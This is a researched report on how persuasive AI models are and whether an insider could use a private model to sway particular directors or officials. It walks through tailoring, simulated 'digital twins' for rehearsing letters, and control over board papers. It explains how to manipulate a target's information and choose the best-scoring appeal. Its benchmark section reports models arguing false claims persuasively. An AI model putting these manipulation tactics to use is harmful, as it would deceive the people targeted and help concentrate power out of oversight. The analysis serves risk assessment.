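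Tailoring had a surprisingly small effect, given how much people worry about it. The researchers gave the model a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and also trained models on personal details such as age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1. If the same facts persuade most people, knowing who someone is does not help much in choosing which facts to use. But the models had only the information from a short survey, far less than a chief executive learns about a director over five years of meetings.

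Combining the best model, instructions, tailoring and post-training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracies seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

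This suggests that an insider's private edge in this kind of persuasion would come more from private post-training than from a bigger model, and would probably be a few points at most. Reward-model training helped least with the models that were already best. But the estimates are for models from 2025 or earlier, and Hackenburg and colleagues consider their reward model a lower limit on what the method can do. A company determined to build a persuasive model could also collect far more than 56,283 conversations.

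### Why do other results disagree?

In December 2025, the same month as the *Science* paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel) reported that AI and people were about equally persuasive. Across 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, the average difference was a negligible 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favor.

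Most of the conflict comes from which studies the meta-analysis averaged. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model was Claude 3.7, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the 12, people read a single message and couldn't reply. In the *Science* experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than such messages, and if AI wins mainly by producing a lot of information quickly, a short fixed text removes its main advantage. The results also varied much more between studies than chance would explain. The meta-analysis is a fair summary of early AI, mostly writing short texts, but it is weak evidence of how persuasive a 2026 model would be in conversation.

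Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used a different human benchmark, the campaign advertisement. They had 19,145 Americans in two experiments and seven models from late 2025 or shortly before. On whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower in-state rate at state colleges, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people in favor by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with AI raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage the gap was wider, 13.6 points to 5.9, but a technical fault had left the advertisement blank, so the human figure is an adjusted one from an earlier experiment. (These are shares of people, so they aren't comparable with the shifts in average agreement above.)

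A seven-turn conversation, in which the AI wrote over 600 words, takes far longer than watching a short video. A campaign can therefore use the comparison to judge which format persuades more of the people who finish it, but the comparison does not show that AI argues better than a person would. Still, an earlier experiment in a similar setting is a useful point of reference, because it used older models and found no significant difference between AI and advertisements.

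Chen and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that information is what persuades people. The same instruction to rely on facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Across the conversations, calls to action, such as asking someone to sign a petition, were associated with larger changes of mind, while named sources and numbers were not.

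These results conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues had a model rate the prominence of sources and numbers from 1 to 5, which isn't the same as counting checkable claims. A model may also suggest a petition because the person is already starting to agree. But the drop in GPT-5's effect came from a randomized comparison and is hard to explain away. At the very least, telling a model to use facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. The instructions in the contest with the debaters may have made some of the AI persuaders less effective.

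The most capable model isn't necessarily the most persuasive on a given test. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran fifteen models through nine automated tests. In most of the tests, the model tried to persuade another model playing a person. Seven models came first on at least one test. The average correlation between rankings on the eight reliable tests was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the five most advanced models, it was zero.

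Much of the disagreement came from models that refused to follow instructions. Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two on four of the five tests of honest argument but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, partly because it refused every round of a game that involved tricking another model into saying a secret word. When asked to write paragraphs supporting a false claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of them. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced its target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

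A test score therefore reflects both how well a model can persuade and how willing it is to try. If a public model scores poorly on manipulation, a rival can't assume that an insider's unrestricted version would be equally poor at it. But most of the targets were played by GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and fooling it is only weak evidence that a model could fool a person.

### What the experiments leave out

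The participants in the human experiments had volunteered, and those in the contest with the debaters were paid about £12 an hour. Few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes typing to a stranger about public policy. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such conversations are hard to arrange outside a paid survey, and that reaching people may matter more than persuading each of them slightly better. The participants also had little at stake. AI's lead was somewhat smaller among those who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), and a director voting on her own company's future presumably knows far more than either group.

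The participants didn't know whether their partner was an AI, but that may not have mattered much. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that labeling a chatbot as AI made practically no difference to its persuasiveness. Telling people that it was trying to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. That drop is large compared with the effects in the other experiments, which suggests that an insider with obvious motives would be less persuasive.

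The experiments also used strangers, who are a poor substitute for colleagues. People often trust those they know, so an AI that is more persuasive than a champion debater might still be less persuasive than an old friend. An insider could combine the AI's arguments with personal trust by putting them in a letter to someone who trusts her. None of these experiments tested that combination.

All the conversations were typed, which suits AI. In a spoken meeting, AI could not deliver 294 words in less than a second, and a person's voice, standing and patience may count for more. However, other research has found that video is only slightly more persuasive than text, so it would be unwise to rely on face-to-face meetings to cancel AI's lead.

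Finally, each participant heard from only one side. Boards, courts and legislatures usually hear from both, and an opponent can point out that several of the 37 claims are false. *This House Debates AI* comes closer to that situation, with 100 six-turn debates between Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21, so it roughly matched experienced debaters who could rebut its arguments. However, the judges scored performance rather than reporting changes in their own opinions, and the model was old by 2026.

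## Would it work on a particular director or official?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, a persuader who fails with one stranger can make up for it by persuading another, but an insider often has to persuade particular people. The chief executive with a board of nine needs to win over two of six opponents, who know the company well, have lawyers to ask, and may have told colleagues they think the plan is bad. She can't infer much about them from an average effect on strangers. Experiments that tailored an AI's arguments to individuals are more useful evidence, as are those that tried to inform or influence people in office.

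### Does it help to know the person?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for tailoring. In the study, 900 Americans held ten-minute typed debates, either with GPT-4 or with each other, on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants argued for a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

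GPT-4 did best when it had those facts. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opposing side were then 81% higher than in debates between two people who knew nothing about each other. Without the facts, GPT-4 did about as well as people, and having the facts didn't help human debaters. The 81% combines the effects of using AI and of tailoring. Comparing the estimates for GPT-4 with and without the facts suggests that tailoring alone raised the odds by about 49%, which was barely statistically significant.

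In the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring added less than half a point on a scale of 0 to 100. The amount of personal data doesn't explain the difference from the GPT-4 result, because some models in these experiments had more of it than GPT-4 did.

The length of the messages may explain some of it. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so its choice of argument mattered a lot. A model that can make 25 claims in one conversation will probably raise something that matters to the other person even without personal facts, and it can also learn from their replies. The researchers suspect that the personal facts changed which issues GPT-4 raised, because they found no difference in its writing style.

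Having a live opponent may matter too. People who have just argued for one side tend to become more attached to it, and that happened in every version of the debate except the one where GPT-4 used personal facts to tailor its arguments. Tailoring may help more against someone who is arguing back, as a hostile director would. But only 150 debates involved tailored GPT-4, so chance could also have exaggerated the result. On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, tailored GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

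Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested AI persuasion on a decision that, like many board decisions, has several defensible answers. They asked 240 people to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4, then rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and the AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it beforehand. It used the same evidence and sequence of arguments with everyone. For half the participants, it also connected each argument to their job, income, household, values or another fact about their lives.

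The share of participants who changed their ranking was 35% without these personal connections and 59% with them, and the odds of moving further toward the AI's ranking roughly doubled. Matching the AI's conversational style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

The participants who got tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced than the others did, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. A director who watches for signs that she is starting to trust an adviser too much could therefore miss that the adviser is influencing her. But these participants had no money at risk and no position to defend, so the result probably applies better to a director who can't decide between two reasonable plans than to one who thinks the chief executive is already too hard to dismiss.

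Tailoring can also go wrong. In two donation experiments described in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), messages written for the recipient's demographic group raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. Messages written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both. An insider who misjudges a director might therefore do better with a generic letter. She could first test a tailored letter on a digital twin, a language model given data about the director to imitate the director's responses, but that only helps if the imitation is accurate.

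### Can evidence change what officials do?

It can, at least when the policy is easy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian local governments, neither of which involved AI. In one, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a program for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Those who then learned the result of a real study moved their estimates toward it on average, and moved further if the study was large, though about a quarter of them didn't change their estimates.

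The other experiment measured what governments did. At a convention for mayors, the researchers invited a random selection to a 45-minute talk on sending reminder letters to taxpayers, which earlier trials had shown to increase payment. About 38% of those invited came. The researchers checked 15 to 24 months later and estimated that attending had made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. For comparison, 32% of municipalities sent them anyway. Averaged over all the mayors invited, including those who stayed away, the increase was about 4 points.

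This is stronger evidence than a rating given minutes after a conversation, because it shows a lasting change in policy. But reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, so a mayor has little reason to object. The invitation also came from the mayors' own national association, working with well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues caution that officials might respond differently to other sources. A chief executive arguing for her own job security is a much less trusted source. The researchers also accept that recommending the letters without any evidence might have worked as well.

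Officials who are open to evidence can still misread it. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated the effect of a hypothetical school program, saw new results, and estimated it again. The experimenters randomly made the results better or worse than the participant had expected, and varied their precision.

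Vivalt and Coville found that people changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad, and gave too little weight to how precise the evidence was. They calculate that these habits could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than their starting beliefs and the new evidence justified, and to consider a range of plausible effects that was 31% too narrow. An insider could exploit both habits without saying anything false by opening with a promising result from a small pilot. People were more sensitive to precision when they were given the sample size instead of a margin of error, so a cautious director could ask for the sample size.

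Vivalt and Coville also point out that senior officials often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like those in the survey. The easiest way for an insider to influence a minister may therefore be to convince whoever writes the minister's briefings.

Officials also differ in what evidence they find convincing. Nakajima (2021) found that education policymakers in American state and local agencies preferred studies from places like their own. The Brazilian mayors, however, didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. A model with information about such preferences could choose evidence to match them, which might help more than information about someone's age.

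In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 American state legislators about six issues, including guns, taxes and health care. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports that students wrote half of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the other half. According to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, response rates to the two groups of emails differed by 2% overall and not at all on three of the issues.

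A reply shows that an office thought a letter worth answering, but a polite answer doesn't commit the legislator to anything. Some legislators told the researchers that they could spot fakes because the letters lacked local detail or because they knew most of the names in a small district. An insider who writes under her own name doesn't have this problem, and posing as a constituent would be a form of impersonation. The experiment is also old, since it used GPT-3. That model came close to matching students, and the models of 2026 write far better.

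Research on judges shows that AI advice can have little effect on the person who makes the final decision. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies, mostly American, of software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. The software has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and judges often override it.

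Most of these tools are simple statistical formulas that use a few facts, such as age and criminal record. They produce a score and can't answer a judge's objections, so judges' responses to them are a poor guide to how a judge would respond to a model that can generate counterarguments. But judges may also disregard a score for reasons that no prediction addresses, such as wanting to deter other offenders. Similarly, a director might accept a forecast that the restructuring will raise profits and still vote against it, because she thinks a board should be able to dismiss its chief executive.

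### What can an insider add?

None of these experiments tested an AI persuader on a company director, and none gave the persuader an insider's advantages, one of which is time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined the effect of repeated contact. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information.

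In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot, rate it as more competent, and be more willing to take its advice. Tailoring didn't affect closeness or perceived competence. After the first session, both tailored groups were less willing to take advice than the untailored group, though the gap later narrowed. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on.

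The experiment shows that people become more receptive with repeated contact, but not how far an insider could use that, because the chatbot wasn't used to persuade anyone. A chief executive may also have built the same familiarity in person over many years. If so, her advantage doesn't come from the private model, though the model could help her use it.

The same applies to private knowledge. A chief executive may know that one director regrets approving an earlier merger, or that another always follows a particular colleague's advice. She would know this without AI, but the model could give her a better idea of how to use it, perhaps by suggesting a clause that would address the first director's worry.

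Control over information may be more valuable than either. Directors depend on management for much of what they know about the company, and a chief executive can influence which figures reach them, in what order and how long before the meeting. A private model could compare twenty versions of a board paper and predict how each director would react. It could also produce far more material than anyone can check. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims may leave people unable to tell what matters most. A very long board paper that arrives the night before a vote could have the same effect on directors.

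A director might try to get independent advice by asking the company's own public chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to the best AI, its suppliers can still gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for. An insider who could read the director's conversations would also learn what worried her. But tampering with the chatbot or reading private conversations would probably require help from other employees, who might object or report it. The director can avoid both dangers by using a competitor's model, even a slightly worse one.

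### What protects the target?

Expertise offers some protection. Rahman and colleagues found that participants with less investment experience seemed easier to influence, although they had not planned this as a main test. In the contest with the debaters, AI's lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue. But senior people aren't always experts. In Vivalt and Coville's survey, policymakers were more confident than researchers in their initial estimates despite knowing less about the programs. The researchers were still about as prone as the policymakers to the habits that the survey uncovered.

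Staff and rivals can help by supplying what the insider left out. A lawyer can find the clause that a friendly letter leaves out, and an opposing director can ask why the paper covers only the good quarter. This protection is weaker if everyone relies on the same figures from management, and it may weaken if directors get used to asking AI first. In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, people in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice after five days with the chatbot than before.

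The experiment that told people a chatbot was trying to persuade them showed that suspicion also helps people resist. The chief executive could get around that suspicion by having somebody else make the case, such as a respected director who already supports her. A director who has publicly opposed the plan also has to explain any change of mind, so an amendment she can claim as a victory may be more useful to her than a clever argument.

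### From ten points to a majority

Even a modest effect on each director could decide a close vote. Suppose that nine undecided directors vote independently, that approval takes at least five votes, and that private AI help raises each director's chance of voting yes from 40% to 50%. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of approval rises from about 26.7% to 50%.

A gain of 10 points per director therefore becomes a gain of 23 points for the plan. The table compares this with other invented boards, including one like the chief executive's, where she has three votes and needs two more.

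| Board | Chance that each persuadable director votes yes | Chance that the plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine undecided directors who vote independently | 40% → 50% | 26.7% → 50.0% |
| Nine undecided directors who all follow one of their number | 40% → 50% | 40% → 50% |
| Three supporters and six opponents who vote independently | 10% → 20% | 11.4% → 34.5% |
| Three supporters and six opponents who all follow one of their number | 10% → 20% | 10% → 20% |
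| Three supporters, four immovable opponents and two persuadable ones who vote independently | 10% → 20% | 1% → 4% |

Real directors don't vote independently. They read the same papers, share advisers, talk before the meeting and often defer to whoever knows the subject best. If they all follow one person, the chance that the plan passes rises by no more than that person's chance of voting yes does. But the insider can then devote all her preparation to persuading that one director. Talking to each other can also protect directors. If two of them compare their letters and find that the chief executive has made contradictory promises, she could lose all six at once.

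The ten-point figure is even less certain, because most persuasion experiments measure agreement on a scale, and a ten-point rise in agreement isn't a ten-point rise in the chance of a yes vote. A director who moves from 20 to 30 out of 100 still opposes the plan, while one who moves from 45 to 55 may switch sides. Even then she may hesitate, because her vote goes on the record and shareholders could sue over it. She can also ask for a delay, and the effect may fade before the vote.

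A chatbot can also change how people feel without changing what they do. In the charitable-giving experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality altered people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much they gave. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticizes earlier experiments on AI persuasion for mostly measuring beliefs rather than behavior.

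The Brazilian experiment did measure what officials went on to do, and its estimate for the mayors who attended was also ten points. Those mayors had heard about a cheap, useful policy from an organization they trusted. A chief executive who wants to become harder to dismiss can probably expect less from the same effort, unless her private model is far better than a good 45-minute talk.

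## Can influence be rehearsed on a simulated person or institution?

The chief executive could try twenty different arguments on a digital twin of a director and then use the one that worked best. She couldn't approach the real director that many times. If twins were accurate, this would remove much of the guesswork from persuading a particular person.

### How a rehearsal would work

She would first collect what the director has said, written and voted for. To build the twin, she would put that record into a model's prompt with an instruction to answer as the director, or train a model on it. Her private model would then write perhaps a hundred versions of a letter, varying the argument, tone, concession offered and signatory. For each letter, a fresh copy of the twin would rate its support for the plan before and after reading. She would send the real director the letter that raised support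 the most. To rehearse the whole meeting, she could build a twin of every director, let them discuss the plan, and count the votes.

Companies already do much of this with simulated customers. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve such projects, one of which tested the terms in a letter that clients sign when they hire a firm. When the simulated clients had detailed descriptions, acceptance was 17.25 percentage points higher for a letter that revised both payment and liability terms than for one that revised liability alone. Without the descriptions, it was 15.5 points lower. The change in setup reversed which letter did better, though the descriptions may not be the whole reason because the prompts differed in other ways too. Zhu and colleagues treat their results as ideas to test on real people, but a chief executive who needs two particular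 votes has hardly anyone to test on.

Errors can enter at every stage. The record may be thin or misleading, since directors are careful about what they put in writing. The model may also fail to learn much from it. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and three other older models read particular Facebook users' posts and then complete a personality questionnaire as those users. The posts didn't consistently improve the answers, and the models often placed people with extreme traits near the middle. Even a twin that describes a director correctly may react to a letter differently than she would.

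### Why the winning letter disappoints

Choosing the highest-scoring letter makes these errors worse. A letter can score highest because it is persuasive or because the twin overrates it, and the more letters the chief executive tries, the more the top score is likely to reflect the twin's mistakes.

Suppose the letters' real effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the twin's errors are independent of those effects, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The twin's scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points. On average, only 2²/(2² + 4²), or one-fifth, of a letter's apparent advantage is real.

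| Letters tried | Winner's apparent lead over the average letter (points) | Its real lead, on average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 17.2 | 3.4 |

Rehearsal still helps in this example, because a 2.2-point lead is better than none. But the chief executive would expect 11 points, so she might call the vote too early. The example also assumes that the twin's errors are random, which favors her. If the twin has a systematic weakness, a long enough search will find it, and the top-ranked letters will all exploit it.

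Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found a weakness of this kind. They had six persuaders try to change simulated people's opinions of a proposition over four turns. Five were leading language models, and the sixth was a script that only repeated that the proposition was true, or that it was false. The script came second when an ordinary language model played the person, and first when the researchers also gave that model an outline of how the person's beliefs were connected. In one conversation about internet censorship, the script moved the simulated person's opinion by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one point. The researchers didn't try the script on real people, but it would be very surprising if it beat leading models there.

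They also built a simulated person that resisted the script. Their program splits each message into separate claims, estimates how each claim bears on a small network of related beliefs, and updates the probabilities by a fixed rule. A language model then writes the reply. The script came last against this version, and an AI judge rated its conversations about as humanlike as real ones (81 out of 100, compared with 80 for people and 65 for the ordinary simulation). But it was barely better than the ordinary simulation at predicting what individual people believed after a conversation, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145.

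As a precaution, an insider could rank the letters with several simulators, keep one back for a final check, or try fewer letters. These precautions would help less if the simulators had learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

### How accurate are digital twins?

The broadest test of digital twins, led by researchers at Columbia University, gave disappointing results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. 1,784 of these people then took part in 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to misinformation. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions, and the researchers compared their answers with the people's on 164 outcomes chosen in advance.

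Accuracy here means one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, divided by the scale's range. On a scale of 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

| What the simulation was based on | Accuracy | Average correlation |
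|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| A model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The hundreds of extra answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over using demographics alone, which could easily be chance. They did help to rank people, though the correlation was weak, at 0.20. A chief executive might therefore learn a little about which director to approach first, but hardly anything about what that director would say.

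Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better, and the best setup reached a correlation of only 0.23. The personal data may be part of the problem, because even a conventional statistical model trained on up to 650 real people's answers to each new question had a correlation below 0.29.

Peng and colleagues identified five distortions. The twins' answers varied too little from person to person. They followed demographic stereotypes, and they were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. They were also too favorable toward technology and too trusting of other people, and they were too rational and well informed. Most directors are educated and well paid, which should make their twins more accurate. But a twin that is too rational may base its answer on the merits of a restructuring when the real director is voting out of loyalty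 or irritation.

An earlier project reported much better results. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built twins from the transcripts. They originally reported that the twins were 85% accurate on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

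That figure means the twins matched people's answers 85% as often as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The project's high correlation isn't comparable with Columbia's either. Park and colleagues calculated it across many questions for each person, so a model could do well just by predicting common opinions. The Columbia researchers calculated theirs across people for each question, so predicting common opinions doesn't help. The survey also covers familiar subjects on which people have settled views, while many of the Columbia questions were new. According to the researchers, the interviews also state the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions and give grounds for inferring it in about four in ten.

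The interviews still have some value despite these differences. In the current version of the work, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 and leaves out questions that overlap with the interview, twins with only demographic information matched 60.4% of people's answers, compared with 59.3% for giving everyone the most common answer. Twins with both interview and survey data matched 72.8%, not far below the 79.5% rate at which people matched their own answers.

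The improvement disappeared when people made choices with real money. In five economic games, the richer twins were no more accurate than those with only demographics, and neither did better than guessing the average choice. A board vote has consequences, so it may be more like these games than like an opinion survey.

Park and colleagues also ran five psychology experiments on both the people and their twins. Even the most detailed twins exaggerated the experiments' effects, by a median factor of 4.9. They got the relative sizes of the effects nearly right, with a correlation of 0.92, and someone choosing between letters mainly needs to know which works better. But that correlation rests on only five effects, each an average over a large group.

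### Can models simulate officials?

Intelligence analysts already talk to simulated leaders. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), republished from a January 2025 New York Times article, reports that the CIA spent two years developing a chatbot with virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Analysts have long used spies' reports and public information to profile leaders and predict their actions, and the chatbot now helps with this. The CIA's chief technology officer praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had deployed it.

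The report gives no figures for the tool's accuracy. It also doesn't say which information the virtual leaders draw on, or whether anyone uses them to rehearse a negotiation. The CIA evidently thinks the tool is useful but would have trouble proving it, because a president makes few comparable decisions and won't fill in a 500-question survey.

Simulations of legislators are easier to check because legislators vote often and in public. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) simulated 710 members on 47 important votes from 2024. The model got each member's name, country, party and a few other facts, along with anonymized speeches about the proposal. On a measure that balances missed votes against false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.793, compared with 0.666 for predicting that everyone would vote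 yes. The national party was the most useful information. The model almost never predicted an abstention.

The researchers then replaced the speeches with versions arguing the opposite. In the setup used for this test, the score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753, so the model still predicted the real votes fairly well. Some simulated members changed sides, particularly on the far left and far right. Nobody can know whether the real members would have done the same, because they never heard those speeches.

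For an insider, this is the main weakness of the good results. The chief executive already knows that six directors oppose her plan. A simulation that accurately predicts six votes against it doesn't help her work out what would win over two of them.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the committee that sets American interest rates, using AI models as members who analyzed economic data and debated before voting. The system predicted the committee's decisions correctly 93.75% of the time for meetings in 2023 and 2024, which matches 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. That is impressive, but the committee tries not to surprise markets, which makes its decisions easier to predict. Predicting a decision from economic data is also different from predicting how a member would respond to a lobbyist.

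Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, had models simulate the questions individual US Supreme Court justices would ask in 62 real cases. Human reviewers sometimes preferred the simulated questions to the real ones, partly because justices also make procedural remarks. Most of the simulators touched on more than 60% of the legal issues raised in the real hearings, though the best fully covered only 41%. A chief executive could use a similar simulator to prepare for hostile questions, even if it couldn't predict anyone's vote.

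But the simulated justices were too polite, objecting less than 10% of the time when an advocate abruptly conceded the case and began arguing for the other side. A simulated director who failed to object to such things would give the chief executive false confidence. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of these studies simulated a company board.

### Do simulated people change their minds as real people do?

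In 2017 a citizens' panel in South Korea considered whether the country should finish building two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, support for finishing them was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after they had studied the arguments, and 59.2% after a three-day meeting. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) recreated the panel with 498 simulated members based on real survey records, using six models in turn.

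Initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. Support then changed by up to 18 percentage points during discussion, although it had barely changed in the real meeting. All six simulated panels ended with a majority against the reactors. The outcome was similar when the simulated members couldn't see each other's messages, which means that much of the apparent persuasion didn't come from the discussion.

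The simulated members also responded oddly to who was speaking. When the researchers presented an opposing argument as something the simulated member had said earlier, between 81% and 93% switched sides. In every model, fewer switched when the argument came from another participant than when it had no source. In related experiments, about half of the simulated citizens changed sides during a debate, but far fewer did so if the prompt restated their starting position in one line. A chief executive could therefore make a simulated director look stubborn or easily led by adding or deleting such a line. A twin built from more information might behave better, since each simulated panelist had only five facts about the real person, such as age and occupation, plus any restated position.

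Simulated people can also object to different things than real people do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared people's actual replies to ChatGPT with replies that models wrote in their place. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of messages that challenged their opinion and 8.2% of those that endorsed it. A simulation using a GPT-6 model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It mostly objected when the chatbot was wrong, even if the chatbot was agreeing with it. Real users' objections depended much less on whether the chatbot was wrong.

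A twin with this habit might accept a sound argument that the real director would resist, and reject a false claim that she would accept. Another GPT model and two Claude models distinguished challenges from endorsements more like real users do, although all three pushed back too often.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Five people described themselves and then discussed various topics with an AI persuader, which had the same discussions with simulations based on their descriptions. On a 9-point scale, an AI judge gave the persuader an average of 4.94 for its effect on the people and 4.77 for its effect on the simulations. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.45, so the simulations gave some indication of which conversations would go well. However, there were only 50 conversations, and the people didn't report whether they had changed their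 minds.

Han and colleagues also used real discussions from a Reddit forum where people mark the replies that changed their view. They removed the person's last message and had a simulation write it instead. They then compared pairs of discussions, one that had changed someone's mind and one that hadn't. The simulated person seemed more persuaded in the right one about 67% of the time, compared with 60% when the simulation had no profile of the person and 50% by chance. This test is closer to what an insider needs than predicting votes is, because it measures responses to actual arguments. Most of the improvement over chance came from the discussion itself rather than from the profile.

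Giving the persuader the simulated person's profile increased the persuader's effect by 18% on average. This result is less informative because the same profile guided the simulation's behavior. In experiments on real people, the benefit of such tailoring has ranged from almost none to large.

### What could an insider's data add?

The most valuable data would probably be records of how a director had responded to earlier arguments. Board minutes, comments on drafts, and emails from before and after a vote could show what had changed her mind. The twins in these studies had no such records. Adding general information about a person seems to help less. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, the interview-based twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

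An insider's knowledge of who defers to whom could matter more to the result than any one member's digital twin, especially since simulated groups reproduce influence between members badly. She might have to build those relationships into the simulation by hand.

An AI company could also use the enormous number of real conversations people have with its public models to train a better general simulator of how people respond. Park and colleagues gave an open model people's interviews and surveys, and it matched 69.0% of those people's answers. Training it on other participants' data raised this to 75.2%. A company could keep such a simulator private, and outsiders would struggle to copy it without similar data. However, chat logs seldom record whether someone really changed their mind, let alone how they later voted.

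We don't know how much all this would improve a twin, because none of these studies used an insider's private records. The chief executive could run a small test by withholding a director's most recent decisions from the twin and checking whether it predicted them. But if the director had made only a dozen comparable decisions, a good score could easily be luck.

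## How well does AI forecast events?

Public events are a fairer test of forecasting than one director's past decisions, because new elections and interest-rate decisions keep occurring and anyone can check the outcomes. The results matter to an insider because her plans often depend on what a regulator, a rival or a market will do next.

### Scoring a forecast

An event either happens or it doesn't, so nobody can say from one case whether 80% was the right probability. Over many forecasts, though, a scoring rule can separate good forecasters from bad ones. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

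- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Answering 50% every time earns a score of 0.25. The rule also rewards honesty. Someone who believes the chance is 80% can expect an average score of 0.16 if they say so, but a worse score of about 0.20 if they say 99%.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. This also rewards honesty, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9%, which improves her score by about 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong.

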